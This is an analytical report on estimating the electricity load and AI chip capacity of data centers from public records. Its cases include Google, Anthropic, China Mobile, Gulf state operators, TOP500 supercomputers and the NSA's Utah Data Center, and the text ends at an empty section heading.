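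Estimating capacity from cooling equipment can work well. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters wide, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow stated in a permit implies almost the same number. But at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, analysts mistook one kind of cooling unit for another and got 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site with 40 MW of IT power, that range is about 29 to 56 MW. This is not obviously better than dividing a known load by an uncertain load factor.

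Combining several sources gives a better estimate than relying on one. Epoch AI had six estimates of the total facility power of each building at OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, all between 139 and 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

These site estimates don't yet add up to a reliable total for a firm. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 45 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in November 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 78 percent. Its model doesn't cover some standard Amazon buildings, which have no visible cooling fans. Analysts also disagree about the same campuses. Data Center Richness's *Data Centers 2026* reports that Epoch AI expects Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, to be the first to reach 1 GW, while the research firm SemiAnalysis ranks it fourth.

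Companies' statements to investors offer another comparison, although they usually give added capacity rather than the total. In July 2025 Microsoft's chief executive said the company had added more than 2 GW in the previous twelve months. Microsoft's average load rose by about 0.8 GW in the same reporting year. That is at most 41 percent of the new capacity, below the lowest of Guidi and colleagues' load factors. Much of the new capacity was probably still filling up or had opened late in the year.

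Amazon told investors in October 2025 that it had added more than 3.8 GW of power in twelve months. Amazon publishes no electricity total, so this is one of the few figures an analyst can use for the company. At load factors of 0.48 to 0.70, the new capacity would eventually draw 1.8 to 2.7 GW on average. The statement does not show how much of the capacity already had servers in it.

Plans are far less reliable than statements about completed capacity. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* projects that Stargate's US sites will exceed 9 GW by 2029, but only 0.3 GW was running in April 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared announcements with images of a data center in the United Arab Emirates and of xAI's Colossus in Memphis, and found inconsistencies at both. S&P Global's analysts expect Google's data center capacity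 to grow by more than 55 percent by 2030. Google's electricity use grew by 38 percent in 2025, so either that growth is about to slow sharply or the forecast misses much of what Google will build.

### From capacity to chips

The invented data center has a facility capacity of 40 MW. To find its IT power, an analyst divides that capacity by *peak PUE*, the ratio of facility capacity to IT power. Peak PUE is usually a little higher than the annual average PUE because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for most other operators. At 1.2, the data center has about 33 MW of IT power.

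The next ratio is the power needed for each installed chip. Nvidia rates its H100, a common AI chip, at 700 watts. But a standard server with eight of them can draw 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip, because it also contains ordinary processors, memory and fans. Epoch AI adds 14 percent for network switches and other shared equipment, for a total of about 1,450 watts. If AI servers took up all 33 MW, the data center could hold about 23,000 H100s.

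The same building could run fewer of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, but they would do more computing. Each B200 in a large server rack needs about 2,090 watts, so the building could power about 16,000. Each performs about two and a half times as many operations per second as an H100, so together they would equal about 40,000 H100s. Analysts therefore often count chips in *H100-equivalents*, the number of H100s that would have the same total peak speed.

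Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that Google's Omaha site has 237 MW of IT power and 199,000 H100-equivalents, or about 840 per megawatt. It projects 395 MW and 904,000 H100-equivalents in late 2028, or about 2,290 per megawatt. If the projection holds, electricity records would show the site growing by two-thirds while its computing capacity grew more than fourfold.

As a shortcut, Epoch AI multiplies the chips' rated power by 2.5 to estimate facility power for its global totals. For an H100, that gives 1,750 watts, nearly the same as the longer calculation. The ratio is for chips running at full power, so it applies to capacity. Using it on the 24 MW average load would miss chips that were idle during metering.

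A building's capacity can overstate the number of chips installed, because part of the building may be empty. If the operator left the 30 percent allowance that Guidi and colleagues assume, the estimate would fall from 23,000 H100s to about 18,000.

### The share that goes to AI

The example so far assumes that every server in the invented data center is an AI server. Real hyperscalers also use their data centers for search, email, video and ordinary cloud services, and they don't publish the split. Guidi and colleagues could not separate AI from other work at any of the 403 sites they studied.

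National and global estimates are a poor guide to one company. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that US servers with AI chips used about 40 of the 176 TWh that US data centers used in 2023. That share has since risen quickly, so applying it to a later year could give a badly wrong result. Tom's Hardware reports Gartner's estimate that AI servers used 95 TWh worldwide in 2025 and will use 175 TWh in 2026.

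The growth in Google's data-center electricity use gives a rough estimate of AI's share. Google's data centers used more than twice as much electricity in 2025 as in 2022. If AI caused all of the increase, it would account for slightly more than half of the 2025 total. That estimate is too high in one respect, because some of the increase must have come from other services, and too low in another, because Google was already running many AI chips in 2022. These errors partly cancel, so 50 percent is a reasonable central guess, within a reasonable range of 30 to 70 percent.

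The table below applies every step to Google's figures for 2025. The low column combines the assumptions that give the fewest chips, and the high column combines those that give the most. For the last step, 700 H100-equivalents per megawatt would fit a fleet of H100s, 840 is the Omaha figure, and 1,000 would fit a newer mix of chips.

| Step | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average load (GW) | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
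| Facility capacity, at load factors of 0.70, 0.58 and 0.48 (GW) | 6.9 | 8.3 | 10.1 |
| IT power, at peak PUEs of 1.3, 1.2 and 1.1 (GW) | 5.3 | 7.0 | 9.2 |
| IT power for AI, at shares of 30, 50 and 70 percent (GW) | 1.6 | 3.5 | 6.4 |
| H100-equivalents (millions) | 1.1 | 2.9 | 6.4 |

The high estimate is almost six times the low one. The AI share contributes the most to that spread, a factor of 2.3, compared with 1.5 for load factor, 1.4 for computing per megawatt and 1.2 for peak PUE. It is also the hardest to narrow, because no meter reading, permit or power contract records what the servers are doing. The AI share and the load factor are also linked, because AI training keeps servers busier. The modeling that Guidi and colleagues cite gives training sites load factors of 0.62 to 0.75. If most of Google's servers ran AI, its total capacity would probably be near the lower end of the 7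 to 10 GW range.

Counting chips gives an independent estimate of a firm's capacity. Epoch AI estimates who owns the chips by combining Nvidia's disclosures, analysts' estimates and spending figures, according to its *Methodology* (2026). It attributes all TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, to Google. It puts Google's holdings at around 5 million H100-equivalents, about a quarter of the world's total. TPUs provide almost 4 million of these (range 3.1 to 4.5 million). The estimates run to the end of 2025.

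An estimate of 5 million H100-equivalents for Google falls in the upper half of the range from electricity records. At Omaha's 840 H100-equivalents per megawatt, they would need about 6 GW of IT power. Extrapolating Google's load to the end of 2025 at its 38 percent growth rate gives 6.3 to 10.8 GW of IT power company-wide. AI would then use 55 to 95 percent of the total, and the upper end would leave very little for Search, YouTube and the rest of the company.

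The two methods' estimates would agree more closely if some of the chips were not yet running. Epoch AI assumes a delay of about three months between a chip's sale and its use. Google's fleet might also do more computing per megawatt than Omaha, or the chip count might be too high. An outside analyst can't tell which explanation is right, but the comparison suggests that an AI share of 30 percent is too low for Google at the end of 2025, which the electricity figures alone could not have shown.

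### AI developers that rent their computing

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish energy reports like Google's and Microsoft's, and such reports would show little because the two companies rent most of their computing. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Before SpaceX acquired it, xAI was the only large independent AI developer that owned most of the computing it used.

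A cloud company's electricity total covers thousands of customers, so it doesn't show how much capacity any one of them uses. Epoch AI warns that even a perfect analysis of a data center may not reveal its user. Its page on Omaha lists Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, as the user but marks this as speculative. Capacity is also hard to attribute to a laboratory inside a large company. Epoch AI notes that Google rents out much of its computing or assigns it to other work. An analyst who adds an estimate for Anthropic to one for Google will count some of the same megawatts twice.

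The IPO prospectus that Anthropic filed with the SEC in October 2026 lists the company's main suppliers and how much it has agreed to pay them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the prospectus gives no figures in gigawatts and no breakdown by type of chip.

A firm's spending on computing can give a rough upper limit on its current capacity. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion to build, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for buildings and land. To recover the server and network costs over five years and the building and land costs over fifteen, a supplier would need to charge about $6 billion per gigawatt each year, before electricity, interest and profit. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or $17.9 billion at an annual rate,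 which would pay for at most about 3 GW. If suppliers charged twice their construction costs, it would pay for 1.5 GW. Cheaper chips would raise both figures, and TPUs may well be cheaper per watt than the Nvidia hardware used in most cost estimates.

Because Anthropic does little besides AI, an analyst can skip estimating the AI share, which is the weakest step in the estimate for Google. The share of computing that trains new models requires a separate estimate. Tom's Hardware calculates that serving customers took at most 27 percent of Anthropic's computing costs in that half-year, and that training, research and internal use took at least 66 percent.

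Future spending commitments are harder to convert into capacity. Tom's Hardware adds up the deals in the filing to about $800 billion, while *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a lower total. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) explains that the filing uses several overlapping measures and leaves its own total blank. The contracts cover different things. Anthropic will pay the chip company Broadcom about $161 billion to lease TPU equipment for five years, which would be about 6 GW at Epoch AI's hardware cost. Its agreement with SpaceX's AI division, worth up to $120.5 billion, is for the use of Nvidia chips, and either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after early 2027. Adding the two amounts and dividing by one price per gigawatt would give a meaningless result.

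Anthropic may soon leave more records like those analysts use for hyperscalers. Global Data Center Hub reports that the first data center in which Anthropic leases the chips directly began operating in 2026, and that the filing lists Fluidstack as a provider of development and operations services. Some of Anthropic's power and data center arrangements last 20 years, and some planned sites will generate their own electricity from gas. Anthropic has also guaranteed up to $500 million of a landlord's power purchase contract. Analysts looking for these sites in air permits and utility dockets should search for Fluidstack and the landlords as well as Anthropic.

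## State-owned operators

Private firms leave records of the electricity they buy because lenders, utilities, investors and customers want them. A state that owns the data center, the utility and the power plant could arrange the supply internally without publishing any record of it.

China comes closest to that situation. Its central government controls three large telecom companies that run data centers (China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom), the biggest generating companies and State Grid, the utility that serves most of the country. Kim, Behar and colleagues (2026) report in *Powering Data* that State Grid also invests in data centers. They estimate that all Chinese data centers used about 100 TWh of electricity in 2024 but warn that a lack of data makes the total hard to estimate. China Mobile and China Telecom do publish their total electricity use every year, unlike Amazon.

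### Which records survive state ownership

| Record | Why a private firm leaves it | If the state owns every party |
|---|---|---|
| PPA announcement | Lenders and investors want to see a reliable buyer | Little reason remains, because state banks can rely on the state's credit |
| Public file on a utility contract | A regulator has to protect other customers | No reason remains unless the regulator publishes its cases |
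| Sustainability report | Investors and neighbors ask for it | The reason remains if the company sells shares to the public |
| Emissions figures | The firm has made a climate promise, or its customers need the data | The reason remains if the government sets climate targets or foreign customers ask |
| Entry in a ranking | The owner wants prestige | The reason remains and may be stronger |

The first two rows are the records that link power to a particular plant or site, so under state ownership, plant-level and site-level detail tends to disappear before company totals do. China has no equivalent of the Louisiana docket on Meta's campus.

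State ownership also creates some records. SASAC, the agency that holds the central government's shares, has its own list of indicators for the environmental reports of the listed companies it controls, and China Mobile's *2025 Sustainability Report* follows it. State companies also buy equipment through public tenders. In 2024 China Mobile sought bids for 7,994 AI servers, an order that a private hyperscaler would normally not disclose. If each drew 5 to 7 kilowatts, the servers would need 40 to 56 MW in total.

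Local approvals are another source. China's government reviews the energy use of large construction projects, and some provinces post the decisions online with each project's expected yearly electricity use and PUE. Bloomberg's reporters used investment approvals, tenders and company filings to find data centers planned in China's western deserts. According to Kim and colleagues, they found 39 approved projects in Xinjiang and Qinghai that would use more than 115,000 Nvidia chips in total. At the 1,450 watts per H100 used earlier, those chips would need about 170 MW. US export rules bar the sale of such chips to China, so the developers may never install that many.

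### Average load at China Mobile and China Telecom

China Mobile bought 65.28 TWh of electricity in 2025, an average load of 7,452 MW, which is about 1.5 times Alphabet's load that year. China Mobile's state-owned parent holds 68.8 percent of its shares. Because its shares trade in Hong Kong and Shanghai, the company has to meet both exchanges' reporting rules.

China Telecom's *2025 Sustainability (ESG) Report* reports 29,301,703 MWh, an average of 3,345 MW. It covers the headquarters, 31 provincial branches and the specialized subsidiaries. An outside accountant gave the figure limited assurance, the same level Microsoft and Alphabet obtained for theirs.

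China Unicom used at most about 29 TWh of electricity in 2024, an average of 3.3 GW. Telecom operators in Greater China used around 120 TWh that year, according to *Mobile Net Zero 2025 Greater China* (2025), a publication of GSMA, the mobile industry's trade association. China Mobile and China Telecom accounted for 91 TWh of that. The remainder is an upper limit for China Unicom because it also includes operators in Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan.

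Estimating electricity use from emissions is much more accurate for these companies than for Microsoft, where the estimate was 19 percent too low. Both Chinese firms apply one national emission factor to all their purchased electricity, so an analyst doesn't need to know where their sites are. China Mobile reports 35.02 million tonnes of Scope 2 emissions before deducting green power. Dividing this by the national factor of 0.5306 tonnes per megawatt-hour gives 66.0 TWh, which is 1 percent too high. The excess comes from purchased heat, which also counts toward Scope 2.

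The same calculation for China Telecom gives 25.3 TWh, about 14 percent too low, because the company deducts green power before applying the factor. Adding back the 4.2 TWh of green power it reports brings the estimate within 1 percent of the true total.

### Separating data centers from the phone network

These totals can't be read as data-center load. Telecom operators used 120 TWh in 2024, mostly to run phone and broadband networks. That is more than the estimated use of all data centers in China combined. Neither China Mobile nor China Telecom lists data centers separately in its energy table.

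Subtracting the phone network's electricity use from China Telecom's total doesn't give a reliable estimate of its data-center load. The company reports that its base stations use an average of 1,239 kilowatt-hours a year per carrier (one radio channel on one sector of a mast). It manages more than 6 million sectors, according to GSMA's *Utilising AI to Drive Energy Conservation for Enterprises*. If each sector had one carrier, the base stations would use 7.4 TWh a year, a quarter of the company's electricity. With three carriers per sector, they would use three-quarters. China Telecom also shares its mobile network with China Unicom, which makes it harder to tell which company's electricity a mast is using.

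China Mobile's efficiency reporting allows a better estimate. The company reports that its 55 large and extra-large data centers cut their PUE by 1.4 percent to 1.285, "equivalent to annual electricity savings of 120 million kWh". If those savings are 1.4 percent of what the sites would otherwise have used, they use about 8.5 TWh a year, an average of 970 MW. The result is sensitive to rounding. China Mobile also gives the previous year's PUE as 1.30, and a fall from exactly 1.30 to 1.285 would imply about 1,170 MW.

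The number of racks gives a second estimate, which also covers smaller sites. Chinese companies count in "standard racks", each representing 2.5 kilowatts of computing equipment. China Mobile has more than 1.5 million, according to TelecomLead's *China Mobile Reports Stable Revenue Growth in 2025*. Their equipment would draw 3.75 GW if every rack were full and running at full power, but actual use is much lower. China had a little over 9 million standard racks in use at the end of 2024, and dividing the national 100 TWh among them gives an average of about 1.3 kilowatts each, including cooling. At that rate, China Mobile's racks would draw about 1.9 GW.

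China Mobile's data centers therefore probably average between 1 and 2 GW, or 13 to 27 percent of the company's load. The lower figure covers only the large sites, so the two estimates are compatible. Both depend on numbers the company chose to publish for other reasons, and the second also depends on the uncertain national total. The company almost certainly knows the actual figure, because its internal carbon-management platform breaks down energy use by type of site, including data centers and base stations.

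China Unicom's *2025 Sustainability Report* gives more than 1.1 million standard racks, which would draw about 1.4 GW at the national average per rack. In its results for the first half of 2026, the company reported more than 1.15 million racks and a utilization rate above 74 percent. That rate is probably the share of racks that are occupied, so it shouldn't be used as a load factor. China Unicom also says it had built seven "100MW-grade" AI campuses by the end of 2025, which suggests about 700 MW of capacity but doesn't show how much of it is in use.

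An efficiency claim sometimes contains enough information to estimate a single site's load. GSMA reports that China Telecom used AI to adjust the cooling pumps at its Central Intelligent Computing Center, which lowered the PUE by 0.06, to 1.33, and saved 712 MWh a year. Dividing 712 by 0.06 gives about 11,900 MWh a year for the computing equipment, and multiplying that by 1.33 gives 15,800 MWh in total. This is an average load of only 1.8 MW, so the center is small or mostly empty, or China Telecom made the change in only part of it.

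### Computing capacity without the electricity

The state telecoms publish the total speed of their AI equipment, which American hyperscalers don't. China Mobile puts its "intelligent computing capacity" at 92.5 EFLOPS, or 92.5 billion billion operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in AI. An H100 runs at just under 0.001 EFLOPS at that precision, so China Mobile has the equivalent of about 94,000 H100s. That is less than 2 percent of Epoch AI's estimate of Google's capacity.

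H100s with that computing capacity would need about 140 MW of IT power. Chinese chips need more power for the same work, so a fleet made up mostly of them might need 200 to 300 MW. Either way, AI accounts for no more than about 4 percent of the company's 7.5 GW. Applying the 50 percent AI share assumed for Google to that total would have overestimated the company's AI power use by a factor of more than ten.

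The government wants a national computing network under its Eastern Data, Western Computing program, which moves data centers inland. Each company wants credit for its contribution, which gives it a clear reason to publish its computing capacity but also a reason to exaggerate it. The accountants who reviewed China Telecom's electricity use were not asked to review its computing capacity. The companies also define capacity differently. China Telecom reports 46 EFLOPS that it owns and 91 EFLOPS that it can "access", which presumably includes other companies' machines. Adding the larger figure to China Mobile's and China Unicom's could count some of the same chips twice.

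### Private Chinese firms

Alibaba and Tencent, which are private and run large clouds, are the obvious comparison for the state telecoms. Both are listed in Hong Kong and, like the telecoms, must report total energy use by type or explain why they left it out. Both have promised to make their own operations carbon neutral by 2030. Neither runs a phone network, so their energy totals are closer to data-center load, although Alibaba's also covers its retail and logistics businesses.

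Leasing is the main difficulty with these two companies. In 2022 Tencent reported Scope 2 emissions of about 2.35 million tonnes for 2021. At around 0.6 tonnes per megawatt-hour, that is 3.9 TWh, an average of about 450 MW. This estimate excludes leased data centers because Tencent counted their electricity under Scope 3. Some of the missing load may be in the state telecoms' totals, since they rent space to internet companies. An analyst who added a full estimate for Tencent to one for China Telecom could count the same servers twice.

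Electricity figures from firms that specialize in data centers are easier to convert into data-center load. VNET, a Chinese operator listed in New York, used 1,253,719 MWh of renewable power in 2025, or 36 percent of its total, according to Rallies' *VNET Raises 36% Renewable Energy Use, Launches Hyperscale 2.0*. That implies a total of about 3.5 TWh, or an average load of about 400 MW. Ownership in China is often mixed, and a state-owned group from Shandong province bought a large stake in VNET in 2023.

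The state also influences private operators. Kim and colleagues note that Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei operate in the national computing hubs under central policy guidance and long-term agreements with local governments. For an analyst, the most important difference between China Mobile and Alibaba is that China Mobile also runs a phone network.

### Green-power rules and certificates

China now requires new data centers in its national computing hubs to get at least 80 percent of their electricity from green sources. The government checks this with certificates, each representing one megawatt-hour of renewable power. A company can buy certificates alone or together with the power. The authorities publish how many certificates they issue and how many are traded, but outsiders usually learn how many a particular company holds only if the company reports it.

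The rule gives companies a reason to buy green power and disclose the purchases. China Mobile's green power purchases rose from 0.16 TWh in 2023 to 5.52 TWh in 2025, while its total electricity use grew by 7 percent. Like Microsoft's market-based emissions, these purchases can't be used to infer how much load changed.

The 80 percent requirement gives a rough upper limit on electricity use by the data centers it covers. If China Mobile complies, and if its reported purchases include all the green power that counts, those data centers use at most 6.9 TWh (5.52 TWh divided by 0.8), an average of 790 MW. The same calculation for China Telecom gives 600 MW. The true figures could be much lower, because the companies also buy green power for offices, base stations and older data centers.

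Announcements about individual projects can reveal more. In Ningxia, China Mobile is working with power companies and the local government to connect a data center directly to solar generation. It expects the project to supply nearly 1 billion kilowatt-hours a year and raise the site's share of green electricity to nearly 100 percent. That implies the data center would use about 1 TWh a year, an average of 114 MW, or more if it already buys green power from elsewhere. These figures describe planned rather than metered use, but the announcement gives a location and a load, which a typical American PPA does not.

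### State-backed operators in the Gulf

The state-controlled Dubai Electricity and Water Authority (DEWA) generates and delivers the emirate's power, and its subsidiary Moro Hub runs a data center inside DEWA's solar park. No outside seller or lender needs to see a contract between them. DEWA sold 18 percent of its shares to the public in 2022 and publishes accounts, but group accounts cancel out sales between a parent and its subsidiaries, so the electricity sold to Moro Hub doesn't appear in the group's revenue. The best public figure comes from Moro Hub's publicity. The company obtained a Guinness World Record for the largest solar-powered data center and advertises a planned capacity of more than 100 MW.

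Abu Dhabi divides the roles among more companies, most of them backed by the government or its funds. The AI company G42 and its data center business Khazna are building a campus planned to reach 5 GW, including a 1 GW site for OpenAI and its partners. The first 200 MW of that site was due in 2026. A state company, EWEC, buys nearly all the emirate's power from generators and sells it to the distribution companies. Because EWEC is the single buyer, its contracts serve the whole grid and can't be attributed to a particular customer. In 2025 EWEC and the state-owned developer Masdar announced 5.2 GW of solar panels with enough batteries to deliver 1 GW around the clock. The companies linked the project to AI, but the fact that its output matches the size of the OpenAI site isn't evidence that the power will go there.

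Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched an AI company, Humain, in May 2025, and Humain's chief executive soon announced a target of 1.9 GW of data centers by 2030. Humain has no public shareholders who could ask how much of that capacity is running. It gets its electricity from a grid that the state also controls.

The figures for Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia are mostly plans, and they became public largely because the projects needed foreign partners, money and chips. The chips also require approval from a regulator outside the state's control. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, with conditions on security and reporting. At about 2 kilowatts per chip, each company's allowance would draw about 70 MW of IT power, a small fraction of the gigawatts it had announced. The approvals limited the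 companies' imports from the United States at that time, and later approvals may have raised the limit.

### Publicly owned supercomputers

Governments own many of the world's fastest supercomputers and have published their power draw for years. The TOP500, published twice a year, ranks the 500 fastest systems submitted to it by their speed on a standard mathematical test. Most of the leading entries also give the machine's average power during the test. El Capitan, which the US government built at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory for work on nuclear weapons, is listed at about 30 MW. No law or investor required the laboratory to disclose this figure. It submitted the machine because it wanted first place, and a companion ranking for energy efficiency gives owners a reason to report power as well.

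The listed power is for a machine running at full load, so the average over a year will be lower, and the figure normally excludes the building's cooling. Owners can also leave the field blank. Microsoft's Eagle, one of the fastest systems on the list, has no power figure, while a nuclear weapons laboratory has disclosed one for its system.

China used to submit many systems to the TOP500 list. Its Sunway TaihuLight ranked first in 2016 with a published power draw of 15.4 MW, and in June 2020 China had 226 of the 500 systems. By June 2024 it had 80, and it added no new machines to that edition. Part of the fall is less significant than it looks, because many of the earlier entries were ordinary clusters at unnamed internet companies, which vendors had submitted to raise their own counts and which dropped off the list as faster machines arrived.

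The flagship supercomputers missing from the TOP500 ranking are more significant. Chinese researchers have published scientific work done on a newer Sunway machine with tens of millions of processor cores, and unofficial reports in 2021 put its power draw at about 35 MW, but it has never appeared in the ranking. Jack Dongarra, a TOP500 editor, has said that China has machines that could compete for the top places and has linked their absence to American trade restrictions. The United States began blocking sales to Chinese supercomputing centers in 2015 and added seven more organizations to its list in 2021, so a high ranking could attract sanctions.

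China's newest and largest supercomputers, which a verifier would care about most, were the first to go missing from the TOP500. Anyone who relied on that list alone would now conclude that the country's largest public supercomputers date from the 2010s and draw less than 20 MW each.

Companies can abandon a voluntary ranking more easily than stock-exchange rules. The New York Stock Exchange removed all three Chinese telecoms in 2021, after the US government banned investment in companies it linked to the Chinese military. China Unicom still reports to investors in Hong Kong, and China Mobile later listed in Shanghai too. An exchange can't make listed companies disclose everything, since Chinese rules let them withhold state secrets, but it makes a missing annual total easy to notice.

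The first things to check about an unfamiliar state-owned operator are whether it has public shareholders and whether it benefits from appearing large, green or fast. Ownership alone is a poor guide to whether outsiders can estimate its load. The Chinese state holds more than two-thirds of China Mobile, yet an outsider can calculate the company's average load to within a few megawatts, which isn't possible for OpenAI, a private company.

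## Military and intelligence operators

Armed forces and intelligence agencies have no shareholders, so they lack the reason that China Mobile, a publicly traded company, has for publishing its electricity use. They also have a reason to withhold it, because an adversary could use a secret building's power demand to judge what is inside. Their governments write the disclosure rules and can exempt them. Some records are still available, usually because a secret site depends on a civilian organization for something such as a power line or construction work.

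### Why the usual records are missing

The simplest way for a military data center to stay out of energy disclosures is a legal exemption. Article 12 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2023) requires large data centers to report their energy use, but exempts those "used for" defense or civil protection and those that provide services "exclusively with the final aim of" either one. Because of the word "exclusively", a commercial data center with a few military customers probably still has to report. It is less clear whether a building with mostly military work counts as "used for" defense. The aggregates that the Commission publishes also leave out exempt sites, so an analyst can't find them by subtracting known data centers from the totals.

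National rules can add exemptions. *Energy challenges for data centers*, a guide to the French rules by the software vendor Tennaxia, describes a further exemption for operators of facilities whose loss would seriously harm the country's defense, economy or security. Many of those operators could be civilian.

A government can also classify a site's power demand or leave it out of public documents. The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence for the United States, requests construction money from Congress in public budget forms. The NSA's *FY 2026 Military Construction, Defense-Wide* (2025) describes an $885 million, 760,000-square-foot operations building at Fort Meade, Maryland. It lists $12.9 million for electric service but doesn't give the power demand in megawatts. Load can't be inferred from that sum, since the same document lists $2.8 million for electric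 service in a road-widening project.

The NSA also wants $500 million to buy a campus it leases in San Antonio, Texas. The campus includes a data center, but the form gives only the combined floor area of the campus's six facilities. The purchase would make the federal government the owner in place of a private landlord, whose records might have helped an analyst.

The Defense Department reports its energy use mostly in totals too large to show a single data center. Its Annual Energy Management and Resilience Report to Congress gives each military department's total energy use at its bases. The Energy Department also publishes yearly electricity figures for each federal agency, but it treats the Defense Department as one agency. Defense Department buildings use roughly 30 TWh a year, an average of about 3.4 GW. A data center that drew 65 MW all year would account for about 2 percent of that,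 and a mild summer could reduce other electricity use enough to offset it.

Under the Energy Independence and Security Act of 2007, federal agencies enter energy data for their large facilities in a public online system, but they can ask the Energy Department to withhold data for particular sites on national security grounds. Even when the data are public, a "facility" may be an entire base, with one total covering a data center, barracks, workshops and a hospital.

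General government contracts hide individual sites in a similar way. The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for other federal agencies, negotiates *areawide* contracts with utilities. An agency in the utility's territory can then order power under the existing terms, without a separate negotiation that outsiders might notice. The administration also buys power in bulk, and in January 2025 it announced a ten-year purchase from Constellation of more than 10 million MWh for 13 agencies. The purchase averages about 114 MW, but the total does not show how much any one building uses.

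Finally, a base can generate its own power, which reduces how much of its electricity use appears in a utility's records. The US military does this mainly to keep bases running when the public grid fails. The Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2025 Budget Estimates* (2024) include a separate Energy Resilience and Conservation Investment Program, which pays for projects such as generators and local grids.

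### The NSA's Utah Data Center

The power demand of the NSA's data center at Camp Williams, a National Guard base in Utah, was public years before the site opened in 2013. A budget document from May 2009, *NSA Military Construction, Utah Datacenter FY 2010 Budget Estimates*, describes a data center with a 30 MW "technical load" and enough infrastructure to expand to 65 MW. Technical load normally means the power used by the computing equipment, excluding cooling.

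The US Army Corps of Engineers, which managed the construction, then published a request for proposals. The notice, reproduced in the government contracts database HigherGov (2010), called for a "65 MW technical data center" costing more than $500 million. Data Center Knowledge's *More on the NSA Utah Data Center* cites a Corps website for contractors that listed 30 MW for the first phase, with a possible 35 MW more. The website also listed 100,000 square feet of server space and 900,000 square feet for support and administration.

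The Corps had a practical reason to publish these numbers, because contractors need them to design and price the electrical and cooling equipment. The Fort Meade building has a lot of office space, so the missing megawatt figure may reflect the type of building rather than stricter secrecy.

The construction figures still leave a wide range for average load. KSL's *Concerns raised over power costs for NSA center*, a local news report, put the site's total electricity demand at about 65 MW. If that figure covers only the technical load, cooling would add to it. In that case, with an assumed PUE of 1.3 and load factors of 0.48 to 0.70, the 30 MW first phase would average 19 to 27 MW and the full 65 MW would average 41 to 59 MW. Those load factors come from commercial hyperscale sites, and an intelligence agency may run its servers differently.

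The center's early operation may not have matched the plans either. MuckRock's *Calling the NSA's Bluffdale* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the center had suffered at least ten meltdowns in 13 months. MuckRock, which helps people request government records, had asked the NSA for documents about the site's electricity use, and the agency wanted $264 for them.

Utah's Military Installation Development Authority (MIDA), a state agency, was a better source of documents than the NSA. The NSA hired MIDA in 2010 to plan and build the data center's power, water and sewer connections (NSA, 2010). A 2013 state law let MIDA collect a tax of up to 6 percent on the electricity that the utility Rocky Mountain Power sold to the data center. MIDA could not tax the federal government directly, so the law taxed the utility and allowed it to pass on the cost.

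Harvey Davis, an NSA official, complained by email to the governor's staff, writing that stable electricity rates had been a major factor in choosing Utah. The Salt Lake Tribune (2013) obtained the emails through a state open records request. According to Dice's *Utah Set to Exempt NSA Datacenter From Power Tax, After All* (2013), state tax agencies insisted they had told the NSA about the tax law while legislators were debating it, but NSA officials denied this.

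The tax dispute drew attention to the site's electricity use but did not provide a new measurement of it. The Salt Lake Tribune reported that the NSA had released no detailed figures, so journalists relied on Wired magazine's estimate that the center would use $40 million of electricity a year. At 6 percent, the tax would be $2.4 million. If the site drew 65 MW all year, $40 million would work out to 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, a plausible price. Wired may therefore have calculated its estimate from the 65 MW in the construction documents, in which case converting it back to megawatts would provide no new information.

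KSL's 2014 article *Spy center could be exempt from utility tax under new bill* reported that the tax would raise $6 million a year, which is hard to reconcile with those documents. At a 6 percent tax rate, that implies $100 million of electricity a year, or about 160 MW at the same price, far more than the site's planned capacity. The article also repeats the $40 million estimate, so the $6 million is probably a mistake or includes other revenue.

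KSL also reported that the site could need up to 1.7 million gallons of water a day. Evaporating all of it would remove about 180 MW of heat. This is a very loose upper limit on load, because cooling systems drain some of their water and planners allow for the hottest days. Records of actual water use would be a better guide, but the city of Bluffdale resisted releasing them when The Salt Lake Tribune asked for them.

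If MIDA had collected the tax and published the revenue, outsiders could have estimated the NSA's load each year. The tax area contained no private tenants, so all the revenue would have come from the NSA's electricity. They could have divided the revenue by the tax rate to get the NSA's electricity bill, then divided the bill by the utility's price to get megawatt-hours. The price would have been the main source of error, since it depends partly on peak demand.

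It is unclear whether MIDA ever imposed its energy tax on the NSA's data center. Its director described the tax as optional and left it out of the next year's budget. In 2014 state senators considered waiving the tax for the NSA, and a draft bill would have repealed it. A proposed floor amendment to the Utah Legislature's *Military Installation Development Authority Amendments* (2014) struck out the repeal, and the final bill contained neither a repeal nor an exemption for the data center. The Utah Code's *MIDA energy tax* (2026) section still allows the tax, with the same 6 percent maximum, but MIDA can in effect exempt the NSA by not imposing it. In May 2026 the Office of the Utah State Auditor (2026) put MIDA's financial history and project documents on one public website, which would be the first place to look for any revenue from the data center.

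### The Urals power grid in a Soviet magazine

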